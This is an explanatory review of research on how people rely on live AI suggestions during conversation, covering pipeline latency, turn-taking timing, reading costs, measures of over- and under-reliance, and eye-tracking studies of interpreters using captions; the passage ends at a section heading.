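# Cognitive offloading and over-reliance when people read AI suggestions during live conversation

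## What are live AI suggestions, and when does using them become over-reliance?

A live AI suggestion is text or audio that an AI system gives one speaker during a conversation to help them decide what to say next. Smart glasses can show it on the lens, an earbud can play it, and a call-centre screen or a window beside a video call can display it next to the other person's words. The other person usually cannot see or hear it.

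*SocialMind* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for augmented-reality glasses and includes a sample conversation between a researcher and a professor at a conference, with language models playing both people. The professor asks whether any presentation has caught the researcher's attention. The glasses show two bullet points, one of which advises the researcher to mention a talk close to their own work, and a sentence to read aloud that calls a talk on edge AI (AI that runs on the device itself) "quite intriguing". The researcher replies, more curtly, that it was the one about edge AI. A real professor would have had to wait while the researcher read the suggestion, which is 36 words long and takes almost eleven seconds to read in full at the 200 words a minute that Yang and colleagues assume.

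### From microphone to lens

Most of these systems work through the same steps, and delay or error can enter at each.

The microphone picks up both voices, so software first has to work out who is speaking. *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) puts the delay of this step at half a second or more in existing streaming systems. If the software labels the wearer's own question as the partner's in the transcript, the model may draft an answer to it.

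Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. In *LLAMAPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built an earpiece assistant that whispers one to three words. Its recogniser takes in audio in 960-millisecond chunks. The computer processes each chunk in only about 20 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay at this step comes from waiting for the chunk to fill. If the recogniser gets a name or number wrong, the error carries into every later step.

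Next the software gives the language model the recent transcript, often with stored notes about the wearer. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, rebuilt a LlamaPIE-type system and tested it on 28,058 pauses in partly synthetic dialogues. They gave the model only the latest 1,300 characters of conversation, a little over 200 words. Without the notes about the wearer, the share of hints that exactly matched the reference answer fell by 24.7 percentage points. A larger model did not improve this share, though human raters preferred its hints.

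The model has two jobs, deciding whether the moment needs a suggestion and writing one. In Talukder and Haque's data only about 12% of pauses needed a hint. Their gate, a small model that sorts the pauses, fired wrongly at just 3.5% of those that needed nothing. That sounds low, but such pauses make up 88% of the total, and the published rates work out to roughly 870 unneeded hints among 3,700 shown, or nearly one in four. Errors in timing and content also multiply:

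share of needed hints delivered correctly = share of needed moments the gate catches × share of hints that are right at those moments

With their figures, this is about 0.84 × 0.31 = 0.26, which is a strict lower bound on usefulness because exact matching counts near-synonyms as wrong.

Generating the suggestion tends to be the slowest step. The model in SocialMind took 2.8 seconds on average. A more recent assistant, described in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), tracks people's eye movements as they read and took 4.1 seconds from observation to available help. It was not used in conversation, but its chain of steps is similar. In *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace part of the delay to hardware. Large models need more computing power than glasses can provide, so the heavy processing runs in the cloud, which adds latency and makes the glasses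 depend on a connection. Designers can avoid some of the delay by starting before the partner finishes speaking. SocialMind sends unfinished sentences to the model every two seconds, and the model infers what the partner is going to say. This introduces a new source of error, since people do not always finish a sentence the way its beginning suggests.

The display or earpiece comes last. Chen and colleagues' whispers last under a second. SocialMind allows up to 70 words and can refresh them every three seconds, which is enough time to read ten words, although the text stays put if the partner's meaning has not changed. Lateness can spoil a suggestion that was right when the model started writing it. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, points out that technically correct feedback may still do harm if it arrives after the relevant turn.

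### Where people meet them in late 2026

Smart glasses are the most visible setting for live AI suggestions. Even Realities sells a 36-gram pair, the G2, with a feature called Conversate that transcribes a conversation and shows cues such as definitions, background facts and answers to questions. Google's Intelligent Eyewear went on pre-order in November 2026 at $400 or more. Schenck (2026), in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation*, liked the translation but would not use it to hold a conversation. Six of the twelve recent products that Yuan and colleagues list have no display, so they have to deliver suggestions as sound. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research in which shipments of display-free glasses were 139% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Shipment figures don't measure how many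 owners use suggestions while talking, and the number may be small.

The practice is less conspicuous on ordinary screens. Call-centre software can suggest replies to an agent while the customer is still on the line, though the best-known field study of customer-support agents covered typed chat, where a pause is less disruptive. Microsoft Teams and Zoom have assistants that participants can question during a meeting. Some job candidates use overlays that draft answers to an interviewer's questions.

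Live suggestions can help people speak a second language. In Yang and colleagues' trial with 20 volunteers, some felt that they could read English well enough but spoke it poorly, so a sentence on the lens gave them something to say. Translated captions show the wearer what the other person said but leave the reply to the wearer. One deaf owner of the G2 bought it for the captions and switched off the cues because they were distracting.

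Suggestions also differ in who starts them. Pushed suggestions appear unasked, as the G2's cues do, while requested suggestions appear after the user presses, types or speaks, as in Teams and Zoom. Chen and colleagues compared the two with 15 volunteers, who answered questions in mock interviews and trivia conversations. The volunteers began to answer after 3.3 seconds without help, 4.9 seconds with pushed whispers and 13.4 seconds when they had to consult GPT-4o on a web page. Much of the 13.4 seconds was presumably spent operating the chatbot, so requesting a suggestion with a single button might be faster.

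Pushing suggestions to people can also make them feel they have to respond. In *ChatMuse*, Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality headset assistant for group conversation. One participant in an early trial felt pressure to respond to suggestions despite knowing that they were only suggestions. The finished assistant offered support on 88 to 90% of the occasions when its model ran. That is far higher than the 12% of pauses that needed a hint in Talukder and Haque's data, even allowing for the two studies counting different moments.

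### What a speaker hands over

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to change what information a task requires the mind to process, so that the task becomes less demanding. Tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment both count. A pushed suggestion stretches this definition a little, because the speaker's only physical action may be a glance. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a 2022 review, found that people offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes fewer steps to use. If the same holds in conversation, pushed suggestions should draw more offloading than requested ones. However, the review concerns people using tools for their own tasks, and a waiting listener could change how much a speaker offloads.

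Whether offloading is good or bad depends a good deal on what the speaker hands over, which in conversation could be any of four main things.

Memory is the simplest thing to offload. When an Android Authority reviewer trying the G2 glasses chatted about executives at a Lenovo event, the glasses showed each person's position and company. The reviewer still had to decide what to say about them.

A speaker who takes wording from the system already knows what they mean and borrows the phrasing, as a second-language speaker might borrow a translated sentence. Speakers rely on the system more when it also supplies the content, such as a fact, a reason or a topic. One ChatMuse user who knew little about healthcare found the suggestions useful for discussing it. Another accepted the content but not the wording, and described having to "translate it into my own way", which was extra work.

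Judgement covers deciding whether to agree, whether to believe a claim, and whether an offer is fair. If a landlord proposes a higher rent and the lens shows "Accept, this is below market rate", a tenant who says yes on that basis has let the AI supply both the decision and the reason for it.

A single suggestion can mix several of these. The sentence offered to the researcher at the conference contains a topic (content), a way to phrase it (wording) and a description of the talk as intriguing (a small judgement). The researcher kept only the topic. This partial use would not show up in a study that just recorded whether the researcher "used the suggestion".

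### Good and bad suggestions, followed or not

Reliance is how closely a person's words or decisions follow the AI's output. Whether a speaker relies too much or too little depends on how good the suggestion is compared with what they would have said alone.

| | Speaker follows it | Speaker does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good suggestion** (better than the speaker's own answer) | Useful help | Under-reliance |
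| **Bad suggestion** (wrong, or worse than the speaker's own answer) | Over-reliance | Sound refusal |

Obviously bad suggestions are easy to reject. When a G2 owner's wife mentioned that their son wanted to dress up as a dinosaur for Halloween, the glasses displayed a fact-check explaining that a human being cannot turn into one. The owner found it funny and rightly dismissed it. Bad suggestions that look sensible are harder to reject, and it is harder to tell whether using them is over-reliance. In one ChatMuse group, the others were talking about places such as Cuba when the headset wearer remarked that the Bahamas is really sunny and nice. His companions found the turn "very sudden", though the remark was true and one of them thought it was meant to bring a drifting conversation back to its topic. It was probably a worse contribution than he would have made unaided, but nobody can rerun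 the conversation to check. This makes over-reliance hard to measure outside experiments that set the right answer in advance.

To illustrate the two errors, suppose a system gives 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad. Speaker A follows 90 of them and speaker B follows 40. Neither can tell good from bad, so each follows good and bad suggestions at the same rate, and A follows 18 bad ones while B rejects 48 good ones. Speakers C and D each follow 80 suggestions, but C rejects all 20 bad ones and D follows them all, rejecting 20 good ones instead.

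| Speaker (invented) | Followed | Good, followed | Bad, followed (over-reliance) | Good, ignored (under-reliance) | Bad, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 48 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A's errors are mostly over-reliance, and B's are mostly under-reliance. B makes 56 errors to A's 26 but is not necessarily worse off, because ignoring a good suggestion leaves the conversation about where it would have been without the aid, apart from the time spent reading. Following a bad suggestion makes the conversation worse, and if the subject is a salary or a diagnosis, one such error could outweigh many missed improvements.

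C and D show the trouble with adherence, the share of suggestions a person copies or closely reproduces. Both have an adherence of 80%, yet C makes no errors and D makes 40. With the number of good suggestions fixed, adherence settles only the gap between the two kinds of error:

under-reliance errors − over-reliance errors = good suggestions − suggestions followed

The gap is 80 − 80 = 0 for both C and D, which can happen with no errors or with 20 of each kind. Someone has to judge each suggestion to tell which is the case.

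Existing measures often don't establish over-reliance. Zhou and colleagues computed an adoption score from the similarity in meaning between each suggested line and what the wearer said before the next suggestion appeared. The score rose significantly in four of six groups when the assistant adjusted its suggestions to how long the wearer had looked at earlier ones. This shows that what wearers said became more similar to the suggestions, but not that the suggestions were good or that wearers would have said something different without them.

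Low adherence is just as ambiguous. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a personalised language model for a person who communicates through a typing-based speech aid. Each press of the space bar produced a possible continuation, so suggestions appeared at nearly every word. Because most were meant to go unused, ignoring them did not indicate under-reliance.

### Performance with the aid and without it

Chen and colleagues' volunteers had three to five minutes to memorise background material, such as a description of quantum mechanics or the life of a fictional person, before answering questions about it in conversation. They got 37% right without help, 87% with whispers sent automatically, and 89% with GPT-4o on request. This is strong evidence, for a study of 15 people, that the aid works while it is on.

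The study doesn't show unaided performance, meaning how well the volunteers would do with the aid switched off, because everyone took the unaided test first, on a different topic, and nobody answered alone afterwards. A volunteer who repeated each whispered suggestion and immediately forgot it would have scored as well as one who learned from it.

In the 2021 experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, offloading improved immediate performance but weakened later memory. People may also offload more than they need to, as they did in work cited by *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper. These studies used memory tasks, so they apply most directly to a speaker who reads a name off a lens. They are weaker evidence about relying on suggestions for wording, and weaker still about relying on them for judgement.

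Researchers need a separate test with the aid off to find out whether using live suggestions affects how well people converse without them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) used such a test in an experiment on fraction arithmetic with 704 people, most of whom practised with an AI assistant while a control group practised without one. The same design could be used for conversation, although the task is very different. One group would practise conversations with live suggestions and another without, and both would then talk to someone unaided. To show deskilling, a decline in unaided performance caused by using the aid, researchers would also need to measure performance before anyone used it.

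Maier and colleagues note that much research on reliance examines what people do when AI advice may be wrong, but that in learning even correct help can do harm, because it replaces the effort that builds the skill. This complicates the table of good and bad suggestions, since a speaker who followed only good ones would not be over-relying in the sense defined here but could still lose practice at finding the words.

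## Why do live suggestions slow a conversation down?

People usually begin a reply in less time than they need to find the words for it. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes/no questions in ten languages. The turn gap, the silence between one person's turn and the next, averaged 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers had the shortest average, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the longest, at 469, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A later study of 24 languages, cited in the 2025 review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

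Some communities leave longer silences. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, leave an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, which is still little time to read a suggestion.

### Planning a reply while listening

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) compares these gaps with laboratory measurements of how long speech takes to plan. People need about 600 milliseconds from seeing a picture to starting to say its name: roughly 175 to choose the concept, 75 to retrieve the word, and 350 to prepare its sounds. A three-word phrase takes about 900 milliseconds, and a simple sentence describing a scene takes about 1,500. If people waited for their partner to finish before they started planning, most gaps would last between half a second and a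 second and a half.

Levinson and Torreira conclude that people plan while they are still listening. A listener works out early what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining) and roughly what it is about, prepares a reply, and holds it back until the speaker's intonation and grammar show that the turn is ending. A quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues supports this. In some questions the vital clue came early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?"), and in others it came at the end. Brain recordings showed signs of speech production within half a second of the clue, even when the end of the question was still some way off. Meyer (2023) reports in a later review, *Timing in Conversation*, that participants also answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early.

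Laboratory tasks are only roughly comparable to real conversation. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* (2023) points out that many turns in real conversation are short acknowledgements or open with a filler, which needs little planning. Someone who says "Well..." has started on time without working out the rest. Meyer also found that people don't always plan as early as they could. In one experiment, participants who could already see what they would have to describe mostly waited to plan until their partner was about to name the last of four objects. Waiting may have spared them from keeping a finished sentence in memory.

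Listening and planning a reply often overlap, and Levinson and Torreira describe conversation as "constant double tasking" within a single language system. A live suggestion adds reading as a third language task. Experiments in Meyer's review suggest that this reading could interfere with the speaker's own choice of words. People named pictures more slowly when they saw or heard an irrelevant word in their own language, and more slowly still when the word was related in meaning, such as "cat" with a picture of a dog. A common explanation is that both words become active in memory and compete. But people retrieve a word faster if they have just heard or said it.

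If both effects carry over to live suggestions, a suggestion could speed a speaker up when it contains the exact word they want and slow them down when it contains a near alternative. The size of either effect in conversation is hard to predict, because participants in the picture experiments were trying to ignore single words, whereas a person reading a suggestion hopes to use it.

### A time budget

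The simplest cost to estimate is reading time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Most fall between 175 and 300. Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words a minute. The time a suggestion takes is then:

seconds to read = number of words ÷ words per minute × 60

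| Length of suggestion | Average reader | Most adults | Reading it aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 1.0 s | 0.8 to 1.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 12 words | 3.0 s | 2.4 to 4.1 s | 3.9 s |
| 30 words | 7.6 s | 6.0 to 10.3 s | 9.8 s |

These estimates are rough and probably too low for most suggestions, because the reading rates come from people reading without interruption. Someone also following a conversation is likely to read more slowly, and Brysbaert found that people reading English as a second language do too. But a familiar name or a single number may need only a glance.

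Before people can read a suggestion, they have to wait for the model to generate it. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) presents ProbeAssist, a tool that suggests follow-up questions to researchers during video interviews. Full questions, which appeared automatically after the interviewee finished answering, took an average of 1.9 seconds to generate. Keywords, which the interviewer requested with a button, took 3.3 seconds. (These averages are approximate, since the published standard deviations are too large for the ranges given.) With a 1.9-second delay, a 12-word question takes about 4.9 seconds to generate and read, more than twenty times the average gap between turns. The interviewer then has to decide whether to ask it.

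ProbeAssist used a model from 2025, but newer models can be just as slow. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested six speech systems at 482 points in unscripted conversation where a speaker had finished a turn. The hosted services, including GPT Realtime and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, took about 1 to 4 seconds to respond when they used silence to detect the end of a turn, and about 8 seconds when they also used meaning. These systems speak their replies, so the figures are only a guide to how long a written suggestion would take. Two models that listen and talk at the same time were much quicker, but they recalled only 17 to 22% of facts from the conversation, compared with 41 to 60% for the hosted services, which had the advantage of a written transcript.

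Faster models will shorten the wait but not the reading. A 12-word suggestion that appeared instantly would still take three seconds to read.

Some of the generating and reading can happen while the partner is still talking. Suppose the partner speaks for six seconds, the meaning is clear after two, and the model takes 2.8 seconds, as SocialMind's did, so the text appears 4.8 seconds into the turn. An average reader finishes a 4-word cue just before the partner stops, a 12-word one 1.8 seconds afterwards and a 30-word one 6.4 seconds afterwards. Turns averaged six seconds in a small set of German conversations that Meyer describes, but half lasted 3.4 seconds or less. If the meaning of a turn that short also took two seconds to become clear, the text would appear only after the partner had finished. Users also have to read early suggestions during the last part of the partner's turn, when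 they most need to listen for its end.

The budget is roughly in line with Chen and colleagues' earpiece trial, in which whispered suggestions delayed answers by 1.6 seconds.

A speaker can avoid most of the reading delay by reading the suggestion aloud as soon as it appears, but this means committing to a sentence before seeing how it ends. Checking the suggestion first protects against over-reliance but lengthens the silence before the reply.

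### How the other person hears a pause

A delay of a few seconds matters partly because listeners read meaning into silence, as Levinson and Torreira's review shows. An unqualified yes becomes less likely once a gap passes 300 milliseconds, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals, disagreements and other unwelcome replies. In experiments, gaps of 600 milliseconds or longer led listeners to expect bad news. One recorded telephone caller asked whether the other person would be in the office on Monday "by any chance", heard two seconds of silence, and answered "Probably not" himself.

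Someone who spends two seconds reading a suggestion before saying yes could seem reluctant. The pause may also make the conversation less enjoyable. Meyer cites a study in which faster replies were associated with a stronger feeling of connection, although people who already get on well may reply faster. A pause may matter less in a job interview or another formal setting, where Meyer expects longer gaps anyway.

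Interviewers who used ProbeAssist, an AI suggestion tool, worried about how their pauses came across. Eighteen interviewers each held three simulated interviews with the same trained role-player, first without AI and then with each version of the tool. Many described awkward silences, and one pointed out that the interviewee "doesn't know I'm waiting". Some good suggestions arrived after the conversation had moved on, and one interviewer felt it would be weird to go back to them.

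Good suggestions could also take more effort than bad ones. Interviewers dismissed a poor suggestion immediately but had to compare a promising one with the question they already had in mind. "The better it is, the higher the mental workload," one interviewer said. Even so, their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three interviews.

The interviews got longer, from 10.1 minutes without AI to 12.7 with pushed questions and 13.8 with requested keywords. But the interviewers also asked more follow-up questions, averaging 5.8 without AI, 8.7 with pushed questions and 9.8 with requested keywords, so the added length doesn't show that the pace dropped. The extra time comes to a little under a minute per additional question, and asking and answering a question could easily take that long. The unassisted interview always came first, so practice may also explain some of the change.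 Liu and colleagues did not report how long the silences lasted.

### Typing a request in the middle of a discussion

Requested suggestions can take far longer when the speaker has to type the request. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a tool named AISA with 31 teams, each made up of two native English speakers and one native Chinese speaker who had lived in an English-speaking country for less than a year. After a practice round, each team held two discussions of up to ten minutes about which salvaged items would matter most for survival, one set in a desert and one at sea. The Chinese speaker had AISA in one discussion, and the researchers varied whether that discussion came first or second.

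To use AISA, the speaker typed a word, phrase or half-formed sentence in Chinese, English or a mixture. The software sent this to GPT-4 with a description of the task and the transcript so far, then displayed a reply written as if by the speaker. In the researchers' example, a user types "torch" and the Chinese for "calling for help at night". AISA suggests considering the torch because it would be a useful signal at night, and the user makes the same point in slightly different words.

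The non-native speakers used AISA 76 times, or about two and a half times each. Qin and colleagues sorted the requests into four types and timed each request from the first keystroke until the speaker pressed Enter.

| What the user typed | Uses | Average input time |
|---|---|---|
| A word to translate | 5 | 7.6 s |
| A viewpoint to turn into a full sentence | 23 | 20.3 s |
| Keywords only, such as "rope" | 12 | 27.4 s |
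| A decision, to be backed up with reasons | 36 | 87.3 s |
| All requests | 76 | 52.3 s |

Requests for reasons made up just under half of the uses but 79% of the input time. They took 160 keystrokes on average, compared with 44 for requests for a viewpoint. Qin and colleagues suggest that users asking for reasons had to roughly rank the items, condense the ranking into something short enough to type, and revise it as the native speakers raised new points. Across all requests, the average user spent just over two minutes typing in a discussion that lasted ten minutes at most.

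The input times don't include waiting for the model or reading its reply. One reply to a request for reasons about a map and a plastic sheet was 58 words long. An average adult would need about 15 seconds to read it silently, and a second-language reader would probably need longer.

The two native speakers could still talk while the third person typed, so the teams did not necessarily sit in silence for 87 seconds. The study did not measure turn gaps. Much of the burden fell on the user, who had to type and follow the discussion at the same time. Twenty of the 31 users described typing the request as particularly challenging. One, a slow typist, gave up after two attempts. Another said the tool sometimes could not keep up with the conversation, so they missed parts of it.

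The non-native speakers rated their speaking competence at 3.36 out of 7 with AISA and 3.23 without it, their anxiety at 3.71 and 3.62, and their workload at 3.44 and 3.31. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 31 users, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The competence questions covered only grammar, verb tense and misused words, so they could not measure improvement in the content of what people said.

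The interviews suggest that AISA may have helped. Thirteen users said it turned scattered ideas into something organised, and one saw the native speakers nod and accept an argument that followed its suggestions. Qin and colleagues did not ask the native speakers for their view. AISA also made the task easier for one user by explaining what plastic sheeting could be used for, but users said that typing, reading and fitting the suggestions to their own ideas added work. These effects on workload may have roughly cancelled out in the ratings.

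Two users felt that the tool was manipulating or controlling them. One compared using it to sitting an exam with the answers in view, where you are strongly tempted to look even if you know you should work the answer out yourself. The other said that reading the text out as soon as it appeared could mean that "what I say is not what I think", and wanted more time to review it, which would have lengthened the pause.

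### Translating the speaker's own words and asking for patience

In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then built a tool that translated what the user wanted to say instead of writing an argument for them. The user spoke or typed in Chinese, and GPT-4o displayed the English. When the user spoke to the tool, it automatically muted their microphone to the other person. Meanwhile, the partner saw a flashing red border around the user's video and the message "Please be patient, I am using a translation tool now", and could respond with an emoji or a short note.

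Twenty-five pairs, each with one native English speaker and one native Chinese speaker, played a game with and without the tool. The Chinese speaker described where figures were on a canvas, and the English speaker, who could not see it, moved figures on a second canvas to match. The Chinese speakers then rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Rating by the non-native speaker | With the tool | Without it | Statistically significant? |
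|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking self-efficacy (confidence in speaking well enough for the task) | 5.64 | 4.54 | Yes |
| Workload | 3.63 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Interactional anxiety (worry about disrupting the conversation or about the partner's attitude) | 4.33 | 5.00 | No |

The drop in anxiety narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The analysis treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, although the same 25 people gave both. Comparing each person's two ratings directly is normally more sensitive and might have shown a significant drop.

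Anxiety did fall significantly, from 5.89 to 4.89, among users who rated their English as below average, and their workload fell from 4.79 to 3.75. But there were only six of these users, and these were two of nine comparisons across three levels of proficiency, which makes a chance result more likely. It is plausible that people with weaker English benefit most, but this study is weak evidence for it.

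The tool more clearly improved how users felt than how smoothly the conversation flowed. Among the statements about its usefulness, users gave their lowest rating, 4.75, to the one saying that it made communication smoother and reduced awkward pauses. Their partners noticed no significant improvement in fluency. Still, 21 of the 25 partners found the tool acceptable, and one thought the delay was about as long as a person would have needed to think without it.

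The notice may have helped by explaining a silence that a partner might otherwise have taken for reluctance or confusion. Many users also apologised aloud and said they needed to use the tool, which anyone can do without special software. Explaining the pause this way means disclosing the tool, so it is no use to a job candidate who is hiding an overlay from the interviewer. Even open use may be uncomfortable when the stakes are higher. Two users thought the tool would be awkward or impractical in settings such as an interview or a meeting with a tutor.

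### Is it easier to hand over wording than content?

In the 2026 study, users decided what to say and the tool translated it into English. In the 2025 study, users often relied on the tool, AISA, for content as well as wording. Of their 76 requests, 48 asked for reasons or gave only keywords, usually in the hope of getting ideas. Workload fell significantly with the translation tool but not with AISA, which suggests that using a tool for wording may be less demanding than using it for content.

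Asking for reasons should slow a speaker down more than asking for wording, because there is more to check. A speaker who already knows what they mean only has to check that the suggested sentence means the same thing. A speaker who asks for reasons also has to decide whether the reasons are sound and whether they believe them. The input times for AISA are consistent with this. With the same tool and the same kind of task, input took 20 seconds for putting a viewpoint into a sentence and 87 seconds for backing up a decision. But users chose what to ask for, and they may have asked for reasons when they were already struggling. The requests for reasons were also much longer, so they would have taken more time to type whatever their purpose.

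Suggested wording can also be hard to check. Four users of AISA said it sometimes gave them unfamiliar words or complicated sentences. The people who most need a translation may be those with weak English, who may also find it hardest to check whether the translation matches what they meant.

The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. In the 2026 study, 129 of 151 requests began with speech. Research cited in the AISA paper found that speaking is about three times as fast as typing, which alone could account for much of the lower workload. The tasks also called for different kinds of help. A survival discussion requires opinions and reasons, while users in the game only had to describe figures already on the screen. AISA users had to keep up with two native speakers instead of one. The studies measured anxiety with different questionnaires, one about mistakes in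 English and the other about confidence.

Even within the 2026 study, translation and the notice to the partner were introduced together, so Qin, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by keeping the task and the input method fixed and comparing four versions of the tool: translation with and without the notice, and AI-written content with and without it. It would also need to time the gaps between turns to show whether a tool that makes speakers feel better also makes the conversation faster.

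## Does attention move from the other person to the text?

People who read a suggestion during a conversation usually look away from the other person for at least a moment. It is harder to tell whether they also stop listening. Tests of conversation aids on headsets have relied mostly on questionnaires. The gaze measurements closest to this situation come from simultaneous interpreters, who translate a speech aloud while the speaker is still talking and can now read live captions as they do it.

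### What eye tracking can show

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. Researchers add up the fixations, or moments when the eye rests on one spot, for each part of a screen, such as the speaker's face or a block of captions. They often assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. Yuan and Wang (2023), in *Cognitive processing of the extra visual layer of live captioning*, take this idea from the psychologists Just and Carpenter, who proposed that the mind processes what the eye is fixed on with "no appreciable lag". The assumption may be fair for reading, but it doesn't account for hearing. A person can read one sentence while listening to the next, or look straight at a speaker without taking anything in.

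Interpreters often read words they have already heard. In *From sight to insight*, Guo, Xie and colleagues review two studies of professionals who had the full text of a speech in front of them. Seeber and colleagues found that the interpreters were typically looking at the sentence before the one the speaker had reached. Zou and colleagues found that reading trailed hearing by about four seconds. This suggests that the interpreters followed the speech by ear and used the text as a memory aid while they spoke, although a text also lets people catch up on something they missed.

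When text and speech differ, people may follow the text. In another experiment in that review, Chmiel and colleagues gave professional interpreters a text that sometimes differed from what the speaker said. The interpreters got 90% of the test items right when the text matched the speech and 25% when it did not. They may have missed the spoken word, or heard it and trusted the written one. Gaze data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

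The length of each fixation is even harder to interpret. The students in Guo and colleagues' study looked at the speaker for an average of 0.33 seconds at a time and at the captions for 0.24 seconds, which the researchers took as a sign that watching the speaker required more effort. But Peng, Wang and Chen point out in *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting* that fixations tend to last longer when people look at a scene than when they read. The difference could therefore appear even if watching the speaker and reading the captions took the same effort.

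A more direct test of listening is to check what people missed, by asking them what the other person said or by counting what an interpreter left out. Researchers can also ask the other person how attentive the reader seemed. How attentive the reader seems matters for the relationship, but the other person can be wrong about where the reader's attention is.

### Interpreters with live captions

Guo and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 27 students with little experience of simultaneous interpreting as they interpreted a four-minute Chinese speech into English. The speaker appeared on the left of the screen, and captions appeared word by word on the right. The 23 students with usable eye data looked at the captions for 85% of the time they spent looking at either the speaker or the captions. Students varied widely. One never looked at the speaker, and another, who had found the captions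 distracting during practice, looked at them for only 2.5% of that time.

The students estimated that they had given the captions 54% of their attention. They were comparing attention to the captions with attention to the sound, while the eye tracker measured time spent looking at the captions against time spent looking at the speaker's image. A student could spend 85% of the time looking at the captions and still put nearly half of their effort into listening, so the lower estimate doesn't show that the students were unaware of how much they were reading. The eye tracker also recorded gaze on the screen for an average of only about half of the task, before the researchers excluded the four weakest recordings, and nobody knows where the students were looking the rest of the time.

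On average, the students began to interpret a sentence 12.2 seconds after the speaker started it, compared with roughly three to seven seconds in earlier studies of students working from Mandarin into English. The lag grew by about 1.7 seconds with each sentence until a new page of captions began. The students first looked at a sentence about 7.9 seconds before interpreting it, so they had usually heard about four seconds of it before they started reading, much like the professionals in Zou and colleagues' study.

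Some students said that seeing the whole text made them feel they had to include all of it, and some struggled to stay focused on the sound. Both could have slowed them down. But every student had captions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the lag the captions caused. Beginners may be slow anyway, and falling behind is less risky when the words stay on the screen.

Yuan and Wang compared interpreting with and without captions. Thirteen trainees, each with at least six months of practice in simultaneous interpreting, worked from English into Chinese on Zoom. In passages full of numbers and names, the 11 trainees with usable eye-tracking data spent 76% of their time looking at the captions and 21% looking at the speaker's face. Around the time a number or name appeared, they looked almost entirely at the captions.

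Looking there seems to have helped, since the error rate in those passages was 23% with captions and 54% without. Only one half of the speech had captions, so differences between the halves might explain some of the gap, although Yuan and Wang matched the passages for speed and reading difficulty. They scored only numbers and names in this comparison, so it does not show whether the trainees missed other things while looking for these.

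Peng and colleagues had 30 student interpreters each interpret four English speeches into Chinese: one with audio alone, one with audio and video of the speaker, one with audio and a transcript, and one with all three. They rotated the speeches and conditions between students and excluded one student who already knew some of the material. Four raters scored each whole performance for completeness, fluency and language on eight-point scales, for a maximum total of 24.

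| What the students had | Average quality score |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 13.5 |
| Audio and video | 14.0 |
| Audio and transcript | 16.8 |
| Audio, video and transcript | 17.5 |

Adding the transcript improved quality significantly, whether or not the students could see the speaker. Adding the video made no significant difference. Students also rated their workload significantly lower with audio and a transcript than with audio alone or audio and video. Adding the transcript to audio and video is the closest match to adding text to a face-to-face conversation. This improved quality, but Peng and colleagues did not report a significant drop in workload.

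When all three were available, the students looked overwhelmingly at the transcript. The published percentages for the transcript and the video appear to be swapped. Based on the written conclusion, they should be about 93% for the transcript and 4% for the speaker. In interviews, 27 of the 29 students said they concentrated mainly on the text, and ten of those 27 had trouble following text and sound together. One said, "if I focused on listening, I lost track of the text." Others used the sound to find their place and glanced at the speaker during pauses.

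These results probably make real captions look better than they are. The transcript contained no errors, so the students had little reason to check it against the speech. Peng and colleagues suggest that the lack of errors made the students less vigilant.

Some evidence suggests that interpreters listen less closely when they expect text. Peng and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Defrancq and Fantinuoli in which six student interpreters had live transcripts with the numbers highlighted. They interpreted 94.9% of numbers completely while the transcript was working, but only 50% when it temporarily disappeared. When they had no transcript from the start, they interpreted 69.1% completely. If they had listened as closely with the transcript as without it, losing it should have returned them to about 69%. Six interpreters are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, and surprise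 at losing the transcript may also have hurt their performance.

Text can also narrow what people attend to. Frittella (2023), cited by both Guo and Peng, tested a tool that displayed only terms, names and numbers. Interpreters could get the displayed item right and still make mistakes in the words around it. Similarly, someone wearing a lens that shows only a name or a price could catch the price but miss the condition attached to it.

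### Captions repeat the speaker, while draft translations suggest what to say

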